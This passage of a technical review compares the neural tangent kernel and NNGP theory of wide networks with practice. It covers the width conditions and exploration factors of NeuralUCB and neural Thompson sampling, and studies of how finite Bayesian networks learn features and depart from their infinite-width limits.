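$$\tilde d=\frac{\log\det(I+H/\lambda)}{\log(1+TK/\lambda)},$$

and $H$ is the infinite-width NTK matrix of all $TK$ feature vectors. The proof starts from the fact that in a wide enough network some linear function of the initial gradients equals $h$ at every one of these vectors. The problem then becomes a linear bandit, for which a regret bound already existed. Because the linear function has to match all $TK$ values, the required width grows with the length of the run. The dominant condition is that $m$ exceed a constant times $T^7L^{21}(\log m)^3/\lambda^7$, where $L$ counts the layers of weights. For $T=10{,}000$, $L=2$ and $\lambda=1$, this is about $2\times10^{34}$ before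 the constant and the logarithm.

The networks in the experiments had 20 neurons for synthetic rewards and 100 for real data. Zhou and colleagues noted that the width condition is probably not tight. They replaced $\beta_t$ with a constant, the best of 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10, and on real data kept only the diagonal of $Z_t$. With these changes, NeuralUCB had substantially lower regret than linear methods and a kernel method with an RBF kernel. It also beat the same network with $\epsilon$-greedy exploration, which usually takes the action with the highest predicted reward but sometimes acts at random.

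A variant that kept the gradients fixed at initialisation did worse than the full algorithm, although its regret bound is comparable. This variant is kernel regression with the initial empirical NTK, so it follows the kernel theory most closely. Part of the full algorithm's practical advantage therefore came from learning features, which the theory excludes.

### The exploration factor in theory

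In the infinite-width limit, with training run to the end, the factor in the theorem is

$$\beta_t=s\sqrt{\log\frac{\det Z_t}{\det \lambda I}-2\log\delta}+\sqrt\lambda\,S,$$

where $s$ bounds the size of the noise and $\delta$ is the allowed probability of failure. The constant $S$ must be at least $\sqrt{2\,\mathbf h^\top H^{-1}\mathbf h}$, where $\mathbf h$ lists the true mean rewards of all actions in all rounds. Nobody knows these in advance, so even the idealised factor depends on a guess.

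At finite width the theorem adds corrections for the gap between the network and its linearised version. With $\lambda=1$, the largest is a constant times

$$L^{9/2}\,t^{8/3}\,(1+\sqrt t)\,m^{-1/6}\sqrt{\log m}.$$

The theorem does not specify the constant. If we set it to one, this term is about 330 million after 100 rounds for a network of width 100 with three layers of weights. The rewards in the theorem lie between 0 and 1, so a factor this large makes the predictions irrelevant to the choice of action. Increasing the width to 1,024 only lowers the term to about 280 million, and bringing it below 1 would take a width of about $10^{57}$.

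The regret bound can also be too weak to guarantee anything. *Contextual Bandits with Online Neural Regression* (2023) proves that for some reward functions the NeuralUCB bound is at least $\sqrt{K/2}\,T$, where $K$ is the number of actions. With two or more actions this is at least $T$, which the regret cannot exceed. *Provably and Practically Efficient Neural Contextual Bandits* (2022) reports that Kassraie and Krause changed the algorithm and proved a bound of order $\sqrt{\Gamma T}$ instead of $\Gamma\sqrt T$, where $\Gamma$ measures the complexity of the kernel. For inputs with $d$ components, the known upper limit on $\Gamma$ is about $T^{(d-1)/d}$, so the new bound always grows more slowly than $T$, while the old one could grow faster when $d>2$. But when $d$ is large, the new bound still grows almost as fast as $T$. For $d=20$ it grows like $T^{0.975}$, so 100 times as many rounds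 lower the bound on the average regret by only 11%.

### A test of the factor on six datasets

NeuralUCB's experiments did not use the theoretical factor, so they provide no evidence about it. *On the Disconnect Between Theory and Practice of Neural Networks* (Wenger, Dangel and Kristiadi, 2023) tested it on six standard classification datasets, turned into bandit problems in which each class is an action. The datasets cover telescope signals (2 classes), medieval handwriting (12), printed letters (26), forest cover (7), dry beans (7) and handwritten digits (10).

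Their network had two hidden layers, each with 100 neurons unless stated otherwise. It started from 10 randomly chosen observations, and they retrained it every 100 rounds. The error bars came from the linearised Laplace approximation with KFAC curvature, which is a less crude simplification than NeuralUCB's diagonal matrix. They ran every method with five random seeds and compared the following ways of choosing actions:

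- random choice;
- the upper-confidence rule with a constant factor of 0.01, 0.1, 1 or 10;
- the same rule with NeuralUCB's theoretical factor, at widths 100 and 1,024;
- the same rule with a factor of 1 and a prior scale chosen by marginal likelihood, either after each training run or during training.

The theoretical factor grew very large during the run, so the learner explored almost all the time. Its regret was the second worst, after random choice, and often no better than random. Making the network ten times as wide had no visible effect, which agrees with the slow $m^{-1/6}$ decay of the corrections. Wenger and colleagues ran these experiments in the standard parametrisation. The learner also overexplored when they repeated the comparison on the telescope data in the NTK parametrisation.

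A constant factor of 0.01 gave the lowest regret, but finding it took a grid search, and in a real application each trial run would incur regret of its own. Both marginal-likelihood versions avoided trial runs and ranked only slightly lower, with a small difference in cumulative regret throughout. Wenger and colleagues therefore recommend tuning the scale of the variance by marginal likelihood rather than taking it from NTK theory.

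The test did not follow the theorem's algorithm exactly, because weight decay pulled the weights towards zero instead of towards their starting values, and the curvature was approximate. Neither difference can explain the failure, because the same network and the same kind of error bars did well with a smaller factor.

### Is the shape of the variance useful?

The upper-confidence rule uses $\beta_t$ and $\sigma_t$ only through their product $\beta_t\sigma_t$, so error bars that are wider for the right actions can be useful even if the theory gives them a useless scale. The results of Wenger and colleagues are compatible with this, but they are stronger evidence against the theoretical scale than for the relative widths. The best factor was the smallest they tried, and they did not include a learner that ignores uncertainty, so simply following the predictions might have done just as well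 on these datasets.

Better evidence comes from problems that are hard to solve without exploration. In the Wheel bandit, one action gives a high reward in a small region of the feature space, and a safe action gives a moderate reward elsewhere. Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues used it to compare an ordinary Bayesian last layer with their NTK-corrected version. They chose actions by Thompson sampling, which draws a random function from the posterior in each round and takes the best action under that draw. The table shows regret as a percentage of the regret from choosing at random, for three levels of difficulty.

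| Method | Easiest | Hard | Hardest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last layer only | 1.20 | 12.10 | 55.80 |
| With NTK correction | 0.48 | 4.70 | 21.80 |
| Variational last layer | 0.46 | 4.82 | 24.44 |

The correction cut regret by more than half. But it can only raise the variance, so some of the gain may come from more exploration overall rather than a better-shaped variance. The variational last layer did about as well without the NTK, although Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues took its results from an earlier paper. They set the noise level by a rule of thumb, the average of recent squared prediction errors, instead of deriving it from a regret bound.

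### How far ordinary networks are from the kernel regime

Wenger and colleagues also asked more directly whether networks behave as the kernel theory assumes. A known theorem guarantees that natural gradient descent, an optimiser that rescales each step using curvature, converges quickly under two conditions. Write $J_0$ for the initial value of the gradient matrix $J$, also called the Jacobian, and $\mu$ for the smallest eigenvalue of $J_0J_0^\top$, the initial empirical NTK. The first condition is $\mu>0$. The second is that the Jacobian is stable:

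$$\frac{3\,\|J-J_0\|}{\sqrt\mu}\le\frac12\quad\text{for all weights within distance}\quad\frac{3\,|y-f_0(X)|}{\sqrt\mu}\ \text{of the start}.$$

The left-hand side is zero for a perfectly linear model. Wenger and colleagues measured it using five random points at exactly that distance for each of three random starts.

The first experiment used the case that the theorem covers, a ReLU network with one hidden layer, on 16 training points in two dimensions. The first condition held from a width of about 500, but the second failed at every width tested, up to ten million neurons. In theory, the change in the Jacobian shrinks like $m^{-1/6}$, so halving it takes 64 times the width. Deeper networks on the same data were further from linear. For a ten-layer convolutional network (a WideResNet) on 400 CIFAR-10 images, the measure remained many orders of magnitude above the threshold, and more training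 data increased it.

This failure is less damaging to NTK error bars than it sounds, because the condition is sufficient for fast convergence but has not been shown to be necessary. The condition must also hold for all weights within a certain distance, including many that training would never reach. Lee and colleagues' 2019 experiments had found close agreement between trained networks and their linearised versions at a width of 2,048. The failure does show that the guarantee is unavailable at any realistic width. It does not directly affect methods such as NUQLS, which linearise around the trained weights.

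Another experiment measured forgetting. In the kernel regime the weights barely move, so learning a new task should disturb earlier ones less. When a small network learned nine rotated versions of the MNIST digits in turn, forgetting fell steadily as the width grew, and the relative change in the weights approached zero. When WideResNets learned sequences of image tasks for five epochs each, wider networks also forgot less, but mainly because they had learned less in the first place. After 50 epochs per task, width no longer helped, and the weights still moved a long way.

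In a simpler illustration, Wenger and colleagues compared a network of width 128, with about 50,000 weights, to its infinite-width limit on a regression problem. The two made very different predictions and had different error bars, and making the network ten times wider hardly improved the match. Hron and colleagues found a close match at width 100, but they tested the Bayesian posterior, whose limit involves only the NNGP kernel. Wenger and colleagues used error bars from the NTK, which Chiefa and colleagues found to be much less stable than the NNGP kernel in small networks.

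Liu, Tai and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *Issues with Neural Tangent Kernel Approach to Neural Networks*. Adding a layer changed the prediction errors of a trained network and its NTK by different amounts. A kernel that does not account for training predicted almost as well as the NTK, which casts doubt on how much the NTK captures about training.

Wenger and colleagues studied architectures in current use, not all wide networks, and they did not examine other infinite-width theories such as μP. They claim that the kernel regime is a poor explanation of why NTK-based methods work at realistic widths, but not that these methods are never competitive.

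### Thompson sampling with wide networks

Thompson sampling chooses actions using posterior samples instead of confidence bounds, so the samples need the right spread. In *Neural Thompson Sampling*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2020) drew a reward for each action from a Gaussian centred on the network's prediction, with a variance like NeuralUCB's, and took the action with the highest draw. Their regret bound has the same $\tilde d\sqrt T$ form as NeuralUCB's and also requires an extremely wide network.

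The experiments used one hidden layer of 100 neurons and a diagonal matrix, with the scale of the standard deviation chosen from a grid that went down to 0.00001. The method was among the best on six classification datasets, and significantly better than all the others on two. It also performed better than NeuralUCB when rewards arrived late, in batches. Without new information between batches, an upper-confidence learner repeats the same choice in similar situations, while random draws continue to vary.

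In *Sample-Then-Optimize Batch Neural Thompson Sampling*, Dai, Shu and colleagues (2022) avoided the large matrix by drawing approximate posterior samples with He and colleagues' added random function. In each round they trained a new network with such a function and chose the input that maximised its output. To choose several inputs at once, they trained several networks independently.

On a one-dimensional test problem, ordinary ensemble members explored less than networks with the added function and never reached the optimum. The method also did well at tuning other learning algorithms and controllers for simulated robots. It generally beat NeuralUCB and neural Thompson sampling. Dai and colleagues attribute this to the diagonal approximation in those methods, which ignores all correlations between weights. If they are right, the shape of the variance matters, but they did not test this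 explanation separately.

Dai and colleagues' finite-width guarantee covers only a variant that trains a linear model on the network's initial gradients. It contains a term of order $T^3m^{-1/8}$, so the width $m$ must grow like $T^{24}$ to make this term negligible. The theory multiplies the posterior standard deviation by $2\log\big(\pi^2t^2|\mathcal X|/(3\delta)\big)$, where $|\mathcal X|$ is the number of candidate inputs. With 1,000 candidates, $t=100$ and $\delta=0.1$, this multiplier is about 39, but they used 1 in their experiments.

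The table compares theory and practice for the three methods. The widths are for $T=10{,}000$, two layers of weights and $\lambda=1$, and leave out constants and logarithmic factors.

| Method | Width in theory | Width in experiments | Scale of exploration in experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeuralUCB | $T^7L^{21}\approx10^{34}$ | 20 and 100 | Best of 0.01 to 10 |
| Neural Thompson sampling | $T^{13}L^{24}\approx10^{59}$ | 100 | Best of 0.00001 to 0.1 |
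| Dai and colleagues, linear variant | $T^{24}=10^{96}$ | Mostly 256 | 1 |

Recent theory has not closed this gap. *Provable Anytime Ensemble Sampling Algorithms in Nonlinear Contextual Bandits* (2025) analyses an ensemble method that needs no confidence sets, but its width condition contains the same $T^{13}L^{24}$ term. *Linear and Neural Dueling Bandits with Delayed Feedback* (2026) studies learners whose feedback is a comparison between two actions, and it still requires a width of order $T^4K^4L^6$. Practice also still departs from theory. *Active Human Feedback Collection via Neural Contextual Dueling Bandits* (2025) replaces the penalty on distance from the starting weights with ordinary weight decay to make the algorithm more practical.

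Oliveira, Wang and colleagues (2025) base their guarantee on the NNGP kernel instead of the NTK. Their paper, *Thompson Sampling in Function Spaces via Neural Operators*, is about physical simulations whose inputs and outputs are functions, such as the permeability of a porous material and the resulting fluid pressure. In each round they retrain a network from new random weights, treat it as a posterior sample, and run the simulation it predicts will be best.

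The theory covers networks with one hidden layer in which only the last layer is trained, because training all layers does not generally give a Bayesian posterior. It assumes exact posterior samples, so it does not give the width a finite network needs. The experiments used deeper networks and trained every layer. The next table shows average regret over each run. The GP method uses the exact NNGP kernel of a three-layer ReLU network, and the fully connected network follows Dai and colleagues.

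| Method | Porous flow, pressure | Porous flow, energy | Shallow water |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random search | 0.077 | 0.309 | 4.632 |
| Thompson sampling with the NNGP | 0.038 | 0.189 | 1.942 |
| Fully connected network | 0.068 | 0.282 | 2.329 |
| Oliveira and colleagues | 0.012 | 0.125 | 0.134 |

Their method had the lowest regret on all three problems, but the comparison is weak evidence about its uncertainty estimates because the method learned from the complete output of each simulation, while the others received only the final score. On these problems, the exact infinite-width kernel did better than the finite fully connected network, which needed more data.

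## Bayesian networks that learn features

Unlike the NNGP, a finite Bayesian network can adapt its kernel to the labels. Hron and colleagues' convergence theorem implies that this effect disappears as the width grows if the dataset is fixed. The effect persists if the labels or the dataset grow with the network. *Beyond NNGP* (Papagiannouli, Trevisan and Zito, 2026) works out which kernel the posterior then selects and compares the theory with samples from a network of 128 hidden neurons.

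### The cost of an unusual kernel

Large-deviation theory describes how quickly the probability of an unlikely event falls as a system grows. For example, the chance of at least 60% heads in $n$ tosses of a fair coin falls roughly like $e^{-0.02n}$. Here 0.02 is the value at 60% of a rate function, which is zero at 50% and positive elsewhere.

The kernel of a network with one hidden layer, given its hidden weights, is also an average of $m$ independent terms, one per neuron. The probability that it comes out close to some other kernel $Q$ instead of the NNGP kernel $K$ therefore falls like $e^{-mR(Q)}$, where $R$ is zero at $K$. Given the kernel, the outputs $f$ are Gaussian with covariance $Q$. An output vector of size $f=\sqrt m\,h$ then has a probability of order $e^{-m\,h^\top Q^{-1}h/2}$. The likeliest way to produce this output minimises the total cost, so the rate function for $h$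 is

$$R_{\text{prior}}(h)=\min_{Q}\Big\{\tfrac12\,h^\top Q^{-1}h+R(Q)\Big\}.$$

If the kernel were fixed at $K$, only the first term would remain. A finite network can also produce a large output if its kernel is unusual.

Papagiannouli and colleagues give the formulas for the simplest case, a single input and the identity activation. If $K=1$, the kernel is a positive number $q$ and $R(q)=\frac12(q-\log q-1)$. For an output of $h=3$, a fixed kernel gives a rate of 4.5, while minimizing over $q$ gives 1.91, at $q=3.54$. At width 100 the probabilities are about $e^{-450}$ and $e^{-191}$. The two rates agree near $h=0$, but for large $h$ the minimized rate grows like $|h|$ instead of $h^2$, so the Gaussian process describes typical outputs well and extreme ones badly. With $L$ hidden layers the rate grows like $|h|^{2/(L+1)}$, so depth makes extreme outputs much more likely. In simulations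 of ten million random ReLU networks at each of four widths from 32 to 256, the frequency of large outputs approached the theoretical rate as the width grew.

### Why the two scalings answer different questions

Moving the kernel away from $K$ has a cost proportional to $m$. An ordinary likelihood does not grow with $m$, so in a wide network the data cannot pay for the move. Papagiannouli and colleagues therefore temper the likelihood, multiplying the squared error by the width:

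$$\text{likelihood}\;\propto\;\exp\Big(-\frac m2\sum_{i=1}^N\big(h(x_i)-y_i\big)^2\Big),\qquad h=\frac{f}{\sqrt m}.$$

The posterior then concentrates on the kernel that minimises

$$R(Q)+\tfrac12\,y^\top(Q_{XX}+I)^{-1}y.$$

The second term is the usual misfit of kernel regression, and it falls as the kernel gets larger in the direction of the labels. Papagiannouli and colleagues proved that the minimum is at the NNGP kernel only if all the labels are zero. In the example with one input and $K=1$, a label of 1 raises the kernel to 1.25 and a label of 2 raises it to 1.90. For the label 2, the prediction at the training input is $2\times1.90/2.90=1.31$, compared with 1 for the fixed kernel.

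Since $m(h-y)^2=(f-\sqrt m\,y)^2$, the tempered posterior is the ordinary posterior of the same network with noise variance 1 and every label multiplied by $\sqrt m$. At width 128, a label of 1 becomes 11.3. Dividing the output $f$ by $\sqrt m$ to get $h$ turns the factor $1/\sqrt m$ in front of the network into $1/m$, the feature-learning scaling. The spread of $h$ shrinks to zero like $1/\sqrt m$ as the width grows.

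So the tempered scaling gives the function and kernel that a wide network learns when the labels are much larger than is typical under the prior, while the standard scaling gives the network's uncertainty when the labels have ordinary size. Lauditi, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2025), in *Adaptive kernel predictors from feature-learning infinite limits of neural networks*, describe feature-learning Bayesian networks similarly. In their infinite-width limit, the network is still a kernel predictor, but its kernel depends on the data. This predictor had lower test loss than fixed kernels on benchmark datasets.

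### Samples at width 128

The experiment used a ReLU network with one hidden layer and six training points, at the inputs $-3,-2,\dots,2$, whose labels step from 0 to 1. Papagiannouli and colleagues used ten chains of a gradient-based Monte Carlo sampler to sample both posteriors at the test input 5, which they chose because the two theories differ more there. The last two rows of the table convert their standard deviations to common units.

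| | Tempered | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.936 | 1.879 |
| Standard deviation as reported | 0.187 | 1.977 |
| Standard deviation of $f$ | 2.12 | 1.98 |
| Standard deviation of $f/\sqrt m$ | 0.187 | 0.175 |

The reported standard deviations differ by a factor of more than ten, mostly because they are in different units. The tempered value refers to $f/\sqrt{128}$ and the standard one to $f$. For a Gaussian process with a fixed kernel, multiplying the labels by $\sqrt m$ and dividing the output by $\sqrt m$ leaves the mean unchanged and divides the standard deviation by $\sqrt m$. This leaves a mean 3% higher and a standard deviation 7% larger for the adaptive kernel to explain. Even that is uncertain, because with a standard deviation of 1.977, reducing the standard error of the mean to 0.057, the difference between the two means, takes about 1,200 independent samples.

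The step function equals 1 at the test input, so both posterior means are far too high. A ReLU network's output keeps rising beyond the data, while the theory's prediction for tanh levels off. The true value is five standard deviations below the mean of the tempered posterior, but less than half a standard deviation below the mean of the standard posterior. The tempered posterior's width is not a useful measure of this error. It is narrow because it assumes label noise with variance 1/128, while the standard posterior assumes a variance of 1.

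### When the data grow with the width

Multiplying labels by $\sqrt m$ is an artificial way to make a kernel adapt. In practice, the number of examples is large compared with the width. Pacelli, Ariosto and colleagues (2022), in *A statistical mechanics framework for Bayesian deep neural networks*, let the number of examples $N$ and the width $m$ grow together with a fixed ratio $\alpha=N/m$. For one hidden layer, noiseless labels and an activation that averages to zero, such as erf, they found that the posterior uses the NNGP kernel multiplied by a single number $r$.

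A short argument gives the equation for $r$. If the hidden neurons' responses $\varphi(w_j\cdot x)$ were exactly Gaussian, then for given output weights $v$ the function $f$ would be a Gaussian process with kernel $rK$, where $r=|v|^2/m$. Before training, $r$ has mean 1 and standard deviation $\sqrt{2/m}$. Noiseless labels change its log-probability to

$$\frac m2\big(\log r-r\big)-\frac N2\Big(\log r+\frac sr\Big),\qquad s=\frac1N\,y^\top K_{XX}^{-1}y,$$

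up to constants and smaller terms. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$r^2+(\alpha-1)\,r-\alpha s=0,\qquad r=\frac{1-\alpha+\sqrt{(1-\alpha)^2+4\alpha s}}{2}.$$

Pacelli and colleagues gave a longer derivation of the same equation. They justified the Gaussian step with a generalised central limit theorem and conjectured that the result is exact in this limit.

The quantity $s$ compares the labels with what the prior expects. If the labels really were a draw from the NNGP prior, $s$ would average 1. Labels twice as large give $s=4$. Choosing the scale of the kernel by marginal likelihood would set $r=s$, while the NNGP keeps $r=1$. A finite network lies between the two, and its width decides where:

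| | $N/m=0.1$ | $N/m=1$ | $N/m=3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $s=0.25$ | 0.93 | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| $s=1$ | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| $s=4$ | 1.23 | 2.00 | 2.61 |

The factor $r$ cancels in the mean prediction $k_*^\top K_{XX}^{-1}y$, so the mean does not change, and the variance is $r$ times the NNGP's. Unlike the NNGP's, these error bars depend on the labels, but only through their overall size. Because $r$ is the same for every test input, it cannot correct a badly shaped kernel. The theory also assumes that the network fits its training data perfectly, so it does not apply when the data far outnumber the neurons.

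This self-correction makes the prior scale less important. Dividing the prior variance of the output weights by 100 also divides the noiseless NNGP variance by 100. Once the prior is narrow enough, though, the finite network's variance falls only about tenfold, because $s$ rises a hundredfold and $r$ grows like $\sqrt{s}$.

Pacelli and colleagues tested the formula with erf networks on images from MNIST and CIFAR-10, labelled 0 or 1, averaging over 450 posterior samples taken 10,000 sampler steps apart. As predicted, test loss rose with width when $s<1$ and fell with width when $s>1$. They conclude that a finite network outperforms its infinite limit when $s<1$. But their test loss is the average error of single networks drawn from the posterior, so it includes the posterior variance as well as the squared error of the mean. In the one-layer theory, the finite network has lower loss only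 because its posterior variance is smaller, and averaging the samples' predictions gives the same result at every width.

The sign of the first correction for deeper ReLU networks follows the same rule, with $s$ computed from the deep kernel. With 100 examples and $N/m=0.1$, the finite network could outperform the infinite-width one only on MNIST and only with fewer than three hidden layers. Deep ReLU kernels are nearly singular, which makes $s$ very large.

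### Depth times data over width

How wide must a deep network be before the NNGP posterior is accurate? Hanin and Jiang (2026), in *Bayesian Inference with Shaped Deep Non-linear MLPs*, studied networks whose depth, width and dataset are all large. They found that the departure from the NNGP depends on the combination

$$\tau=\frac{LN}{m}.$$

To first order in $\tau$, with noiseless labels, the mean prediction stays the same and the variance is multiplied by about $1+(s-1)\tau$. With one hidden layer, this agrees with the equation for $r$ when $N/m$ is small.

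Each layer multiplies the scale of the kernel by a random factor with variance of about $2/m$, so $L$ layers give the logarithm of the scale a variance of about $2L/m$. The derivative of the labels' log-probability with respect to this logarithm is $N(s-1)/2$ at $r=1$. Multiplying the variance by the derivative gives a shift of $(s-1)LN/m$ in the logarithm. Multiplying the labels by $\sqrt m$ multiplies $s$ by $m$, so the shift no longer shrinks as the network gets wider, and the tempered posterior continues to learn features at infinite width.

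The next table gives $\tau$ for three networks that have already appeared.

| Network | Depth $L$ | Width $m$ | Examples $N$ | $LN/m$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step function, Papagiannouli and colleagues | 1 | 128 | 6 | 0.05 |
| Quark distribution, Elmer and colleagues | 3 | 32 | 248 | 23 |
| Digit classifier with 2.8 million weights | 3 | 1,000 | 60,000 | 180 |

For the first network, $s=2$ would increase the variance by about 5%, so its ordinary posterior should be close to the NNGP's. For the other two networks, a first-order formula is useless, and the exact Bayesian posterior need not resemble the NNGP's. The digit classifier would need 1.8 million neurons in each layer to reach $\tau=0.1$. This parameter describes the Bayesian posterior, whereas the Jacobian test of Wenger and colleagues applies to training by gradient descent.

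These values are only a rough guide, because Hanin and Jiang's assumptions exclude all three networks. Hanin and Jiang assume that the activation gets closer to the identity as the network gets deeper, which they call shaping, and that there are fewer examples than input components. They also take depth and width to infinity before letting the dataset grow.

Hanin and Jiang also asked when the marginal likelihood favours a larger $\tau$, in which case they say the data benefit from depth. For linear networks the first-order change is never negative, and for noiseless labels it is proportional to $(s-1)^2$, so depth helps by giving the network more freedom to correct a wrong scale. A ReLU-like activation adds a second term that depends on the signs of the labels. If the inputs are nearly orthogonal with length one, and the noiseless labels are $+1$ and $-1$ in equal numbers, the scale is already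 right. The first term then vanishes and the second is negative, so depth hurts. If all the labels are $+1$, the second term is large and positive. The ReLU kernel makes different inputs more similar with every layer, which suits labels that hardly vary.

For larger values of $\tau$, where an expansion is not enough, *Kernel Renormalization in Bayesian Deep Neural Networks* treats the random kernel of each layer as a Wishart matrix, the sample covariance matrix of Gaussian vectors, so that at most one adjustable scale per layer describes the posterior. Its tests sampled the posteriors of erf networks with 200 neurons per layer on MNIST, with up to about ten layers and about 1,000 examples. Predicted and measured errors agreed closely, with an $R^2$ of 0.993 on training data and 0.999 on test data, but the agreement worsened when depth and dataset were both large. Beyond five layers the posterior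 could also be metastable, meaning that a sampler can stay in one group of solutions for a long time before finding another. According to the theory, the $1/m$ scaling improves test error mainly by reducing the variance rather than by improving the mean.

### When a finite network predicts better

If the true function is a draw from the NNGP prior, no other method has a lower expected squared error than the NNGP posterior mean. A finite network can therefore do better only when that prior is wrong. Yao, Yacoby and colleagues (2022), in *An Empirical Analysis of the Advantages of Finite- v.s. Infinite-Width*, tested this by controlling the mismatch between the prior and the true functions. They drew functions of one variable from Gaussian processes with an RBF kernel and with the NNGP kernels of erf and ReLU networks, 200 functions for each setting. They fitted networks with one hidden layer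 of 2 to 200 neurons to 21 noisy points from each function. The sampler ran four chains of 40,000 steps after a warm-up, so the results should come close to exact inference.

When the NNGP prior matched the process that generated the data, the finite networks always did worse than the NNGP and approached it as they widened. When the prior did not match, narrow networks had lower test error and better log-likelihood, and their advantage grew with the mismatch. Narrow networks also did better on two of three real datasets (building energy and rainfall) but worse on Boston house prices. Yao and colleagues had tuned the NNGP by cross-validation on all three, so poorly chosen settings are unlikely to explain its worse results on the first two.

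They attribute the narrow networks' advantage over the NNGP to heavy-tailed priors. They split each function into cosines of different frequencies and found that narrow networks gave large coefficients more often than the NNGP, both before and after seeing data. A coefficient several times larger than expected is much less probable under a Gaussian prior than under a heavy-tailed one, so it takes stronger evidence to produce one in the posterior. Removing the high frequencies from the network's prior raised its test error, so part of the advantage comes from being able to use those frequencies when they help fit the data.

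Pleiss and Cunningham (2021), in *The Limitations of Large Width in Neural Networks*, describe Bayesian networks as losing adaptability, the ability to fit their features to the data, as width grows. For a fixed hidden layer, the prediction is a kernel regression with that layer's kernel. The posterior mean averages these regressions over the posterior distribution of hidden layers. In an infinitely wide network, all hidden layers give the same kernel, the NNGP kernel, so the average is a single regression.

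Width also changes what a network can represent, since very narrow networks cannot fit complicated functions. To separate the two effects, Pleiss and Cunningham used deep Gaussian processes, in which each hidden unit is itself a random function, so even a model of width 1 can represent almost any function. They proved that these models also become ordinary Gaussian processes as they widen. On a noisy step function, the width-1 model learned a kernel with short-range correlations near the jump and long-range correlations elsewhere. Wider models had a kernel that depended only on the distance between inputs, and they fitted the jump badly.

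On six regression datasets with 231 to 1,000 training examples, deep Gaussian processes had the best test log-likelihood at a width of about 2, and Bayesian neural networks usually at 8 to 16 neurons. The comparison favoured the infinite limit, because Pleiss and Cunningham chose the settings that maximised its marginal likelihood and used them at every width. Adding depth, by contrast, sometimes helped. With the prior covariance held fixed, going from one layer to three raised the log-likelihood from $-0.890$ to $-0.609$ on the Boston data but made no difference on the power plant data.

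These results seem to conflict with the theory in which only the variance changes. A better log-likelihood can come from better variances alone, but Yao and colleagues also found lower squared errors, which depend on the means. Two differences from the theory's setting can explain this. Their labels were noisy, so rescaling the kernel to $rK$ changes its size relative to the noise and therefore changes the mean. Their best networks were also narrow, with at most a few dozen neurons, and at that size the kernel's shape can change as well as its scale. With 21 examples, $LN/m$ ranges from about 10 at width 2 to 0.1 at width 200, where the two models were nearly the same.

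Pleiss and Cunningham also looked for the effect in ordinary networks trained with an L2 penalty on the weights, which corresponds to a Gaussian prior. On CIFAR-10, residual networks with 8 and 14 layers were most accurate at widths between 500 and 1,000. On MNIST, wider networks did worse only when the penalty was strong, and did as well or better when it was very weak. Pleiss and Cunningham held the penalty fixed as the width grew, and tuning it separately for each width might have changed which width was best.

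### Connected means, disconnected predictions

Averaging the weights of two networks trained from different random starts normally gives a network much worse than either, but less so when the networks are very wide. Ryum and Kang (2026), in *Width Can Connect Posterior Means Without Connecting Bayesian Predictions*, asked whether the same holds for Bayesian predictions. They trained mean-field posteriors of the convolutional network ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 at 1, 8, 16 and 32 times its usual width. For three pairs of posteriors at each width, they linearly interpolated the means and standard deviations of the weights from one posterior to the other. The barrier is the largest rise in test loss along this path above a straight line between the losses at its two ends.

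As width increased, the barrier shrank for the single network at the posterior mean but stayed large for the average over 128 sampled networks. At 32 times the usual width, the two kinds of prediction were almost equally accurate at the ends of the path, but at the midpoint, averaging over samples lost most of the mean network's accuracy.

The cause is a drop in each layer's gain at the midpoint between the two networks. Let $M_a$ and $M_b$ be a layer's mean weight matrices in the two networks, and $h_a$ and $h_b$ its inputs. In very wide networks, each matrix maps the other network's input to nearly zero, and the two inputs are nearly orthogonal. At the midpoint the matrix is $(M_a+M_b)/2$ and the input is proportional to $h_a+h_b$, so the output is proportional to $(M_ah_a+M_bh_b)/2$. The output's squared length is half that of one network's output, while the input's squared length has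 doubled, so the gain falls to a quarter. The random noise in the weights stays the same, so it becomes four times as large relative to the signal. The measured ratio was 2.75 at the usual width and between 3.7 and 3.9 at the larger widths.

Ryum and Kang then shrank the standard deviations along the path, halving them at the midpoint and leaving the ends unchanged. With temperature scaling, this removed most of the barrier. Without it, the barrier fell from 1.66 to 0.90 at 16 times the usual width and from 1.59 to 0.72 at 32 times. A wide network that predicts well at its posterior mean may therefore still give poor Bayesian predictions, because the spread of the weights has to suit the solution at that mean.

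The evidence covers only mean-field posteriors, and their standard deviations depended little on the images. In two control runs at 16 times the usual width, training with the KL term alone gave the same standard deviations to within 0.1% at the median. The standard deviations started at 0.01 and ended near 0.026, well below the prior's 0.1, so the length of training largely determined the error bars.
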